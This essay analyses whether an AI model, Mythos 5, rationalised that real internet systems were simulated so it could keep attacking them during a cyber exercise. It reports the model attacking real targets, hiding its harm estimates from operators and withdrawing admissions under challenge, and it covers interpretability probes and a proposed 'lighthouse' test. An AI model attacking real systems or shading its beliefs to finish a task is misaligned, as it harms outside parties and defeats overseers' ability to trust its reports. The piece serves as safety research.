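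The team also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in 25 simulated continuations of the attack. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid justifications, even though its evidence was getting worse. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed. In 18 of the 25 runs, it judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one that it supported a link.

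### Questions in private and under challenge

When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%, even though who reads an answer doesn't affect whether a computer system is real.

This looks more like concealment than motivated reasoning, since an agent that has sincerely convinced itself should say the same thing in private. But Mythos 5 still didn't acknowledge possible harm in 73% of the private answers, so concealment from the operators probably doesn't fully explain this, unless the model doubted that the note was private. The wording itself may also have affected the answers, because telling somebody that an answer is confidential implies there is something to confess.

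Challenging the model had the opposite effect. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite possible harm, it often withdrew its admission, and it once dismissed its own estimate of 5% as "a lazy hedge". The researchers had given it no new evidence about the system. They had only pointed out that its actions conflicted with its belief, and Mythos 5 usually resolved the conflict by changing the belief. This is what we would expect from motivated reasoning, although a model trained to sound consistent might do the same without any drive to finish the task.

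The internal research model acknowledged bias more readily. The question told it that it had accepted signs of simulation and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real. These concessions are weak evidence by themselves, because the question described the bias before asking about it.

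### Readings from inside the models

If Mythos 5 knew the truth while writing something else, its activations might show it. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a network's activations into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly wrote that the environment was simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that typically precede a given word. It found slightly more signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control).

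These readings would support Davidson's picture, but they are weak evidence. Autoencoders of this type can produce fluent descriptions of things that aren't in the activations, and the second tool gives only scores for single words. "Real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which may mean only that the page worked. As Chalmers's distinction between attitudes implies, a network can also represent the possibility that a system is real without believing it. The count of 44 would be more informative if we knew how often the tool outputs "real" when the systems are simulated.

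The researchers also looked for signs of rationalization and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions may simply reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

The internal research model's answers included a rough control. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalization, while none of the answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped did. But if this comparison group was the other 15 answers, there was nearly an even chance of finding no signs in it even if they were equally common in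 both groups.

### Innocent explanations

Mythos 5 was right at first to believe it was in a simulation, because its exercise started in one. It seems to have kept that belief after it reached the real internet. The model had also been told in its prompt that there was no internet access. In July, Anthropic pointed out that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. Many training environments are simulations too, so "simulated" would be a sensible first guess whenever the model was unsure.

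Anchoring is psychologists' term for the error of staying too close to a starting estimate as evidence comes in, and it can occur regardless of what the person wants. A language model's tendency to continue text consistently may also contribute, because a model that has said the internet is simulated hundreds of times in a transcript is more likely to say it again. This could explain why Mythos 5 grew more confident without better evidence, and why a summary partly reset its answers.

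These explanations also predict that errors will favour "simulated", so the direction of the errors can't distinguish them from motivated reasoning. Kunda's method of keeping the evidence the same and changing what the reader stands to lose might. For example, researchers could give a model the same prompt and the same observations in an exercise where only findings from live systems count. If the model still concluded too readily that everything was simulated, it would be anchored. If it started mistaking simulated systems for real ones, it would be believing what suited the task.

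Tim Hua's *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* (2026), a response to Anthropic's July account, argued that current models often "choose" beliefs that let them seem to succeed at a task. Hua also doubted that anyone can reliably tell what a model believes. One commenter thought that Mythos 5 might be well-meaning but confused. But another suggested that a model under pressure both to reason acceptably and to finish its task may find it easiest to decide that nothing is real. This commenter warned that interpretability tools might then correctly report a sincere belief.

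There is good evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, but only moderate evidence that the drive to finish caused the bias. The withdrawn admissions are probably the best sign of it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was most likely to complete the assigned task, but say this is difficult to analyse.

### A biased agent in the correction test

To see what the correction test says of a motivated reasoner, add an Agent D to the earlier three. D has Agent A's payoffs, +1 for attacking a simulation and −9 for attacking a real system, and the same initial probability of 0.05 for "real", which is odds of 1 to 19. The only difference is that D discounts unwelcome evidence. Where Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on "real" by the likelihood ratio L, D multiplies them by the fifth root of L:

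new odds = old odds × L^(1/5)

Suppose both agents find evidence that is 19 times as likely if the system is real as if it isn't. A moves to even odds and stops, since attacking is now worth −4. D updates by only the fifth root of 19, about 1.8, so its probability that the system is real rises only to about 0.09. At that probability, attacking is still worth about +0.13, so D continues.

Once D is certain that the system is real, it stops, so the correction test classifies the failure as a perceptual error, just as it does for A. This is correct in that D's belief was false and its payoffs are the intended ones. But the usual remedy for a perceptual error is better information, which D discounts.

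D can also be mistaken for the reckless Agent B. D stops only when L exceeds about 42. At that point, an unbiased reader with the same starting belief would put the probability of "real" at about 0.69, close to B's threshold of about 0.68. An investigator who assumes that D weighs evidence properly will therefore conclude that it cares as little about harm as B does. Anthropic lists biased reasoning and recklessness as separate problems, but they can lead an agent to stop at almost the same point.

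The correction test sets one of D's beliefs directly but doesn't change how D forms the next one. The internal research model behaved somewhat like this when it left clearly real systems alone but looked for others that might be simulated. To detect the fault, an experimenter has to give the agent evidence rather than certainty and check whether its belief changes as much as it should.

A commenter on Hua's post proposed a practical version, in which agents must consult a "lighthouse" server on the public internet before any attack, and the server always reports that the internet is real. In tests, a copy of the server would sometimes give the same answer falsely. A confused agent should stop when it gets this answer, while a motivated one might find a reason to dismiss it. The commenter also noted a weakness in the proposal, that an agent in a test may ignore the false answer because it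 has correctly worked out that its environment isn't real.

### Where the fault lies

In expected utility theory, an agent's evidence and starting beliefs determine p, and u matters only when the agent chooses an action. In D, u also influences p, because D discounts evidence that is unwelcome given what it wants. It seems better to place the fault in the rule D uses to turn evidence into belief than in u, and to treat that rule as something training can get wrong separately from the goal. An agent with no interest in finishing would have no reason to discount anything, but A has the same payoffs as D and reads the evidence properly, so the payoffs alone can't be the fault.

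Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach conclusions partly because acting on them helps to complete tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. As in the CoinRun problem, two different rules earn the same reward in training. When the environment is simulated, "assume that doubtful systems are simulated" and "believe whatever lets the task continue" lead to the same conclusion. On the real internet, both rules produce errors, which are honest under the first rule but motivated by the task under the second.

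Anthropic's training records give the hypothesis limited support. In one group of computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The rate fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing around an instruction, also became less common. These habits should have become more common if training had directly rewarded them.

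A comparison between two versions of the model is more suggestive. Some training environments make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Its researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more environments of this type. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the model they had both started from. Rewarding the model for giving up seems to have made its reasoning less biased, which fits the idea that the drive to finish had been distorting it. But a model that has learned to stop at an obstacle also has less to justify, so it might score better without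 being any better at judging what is real.
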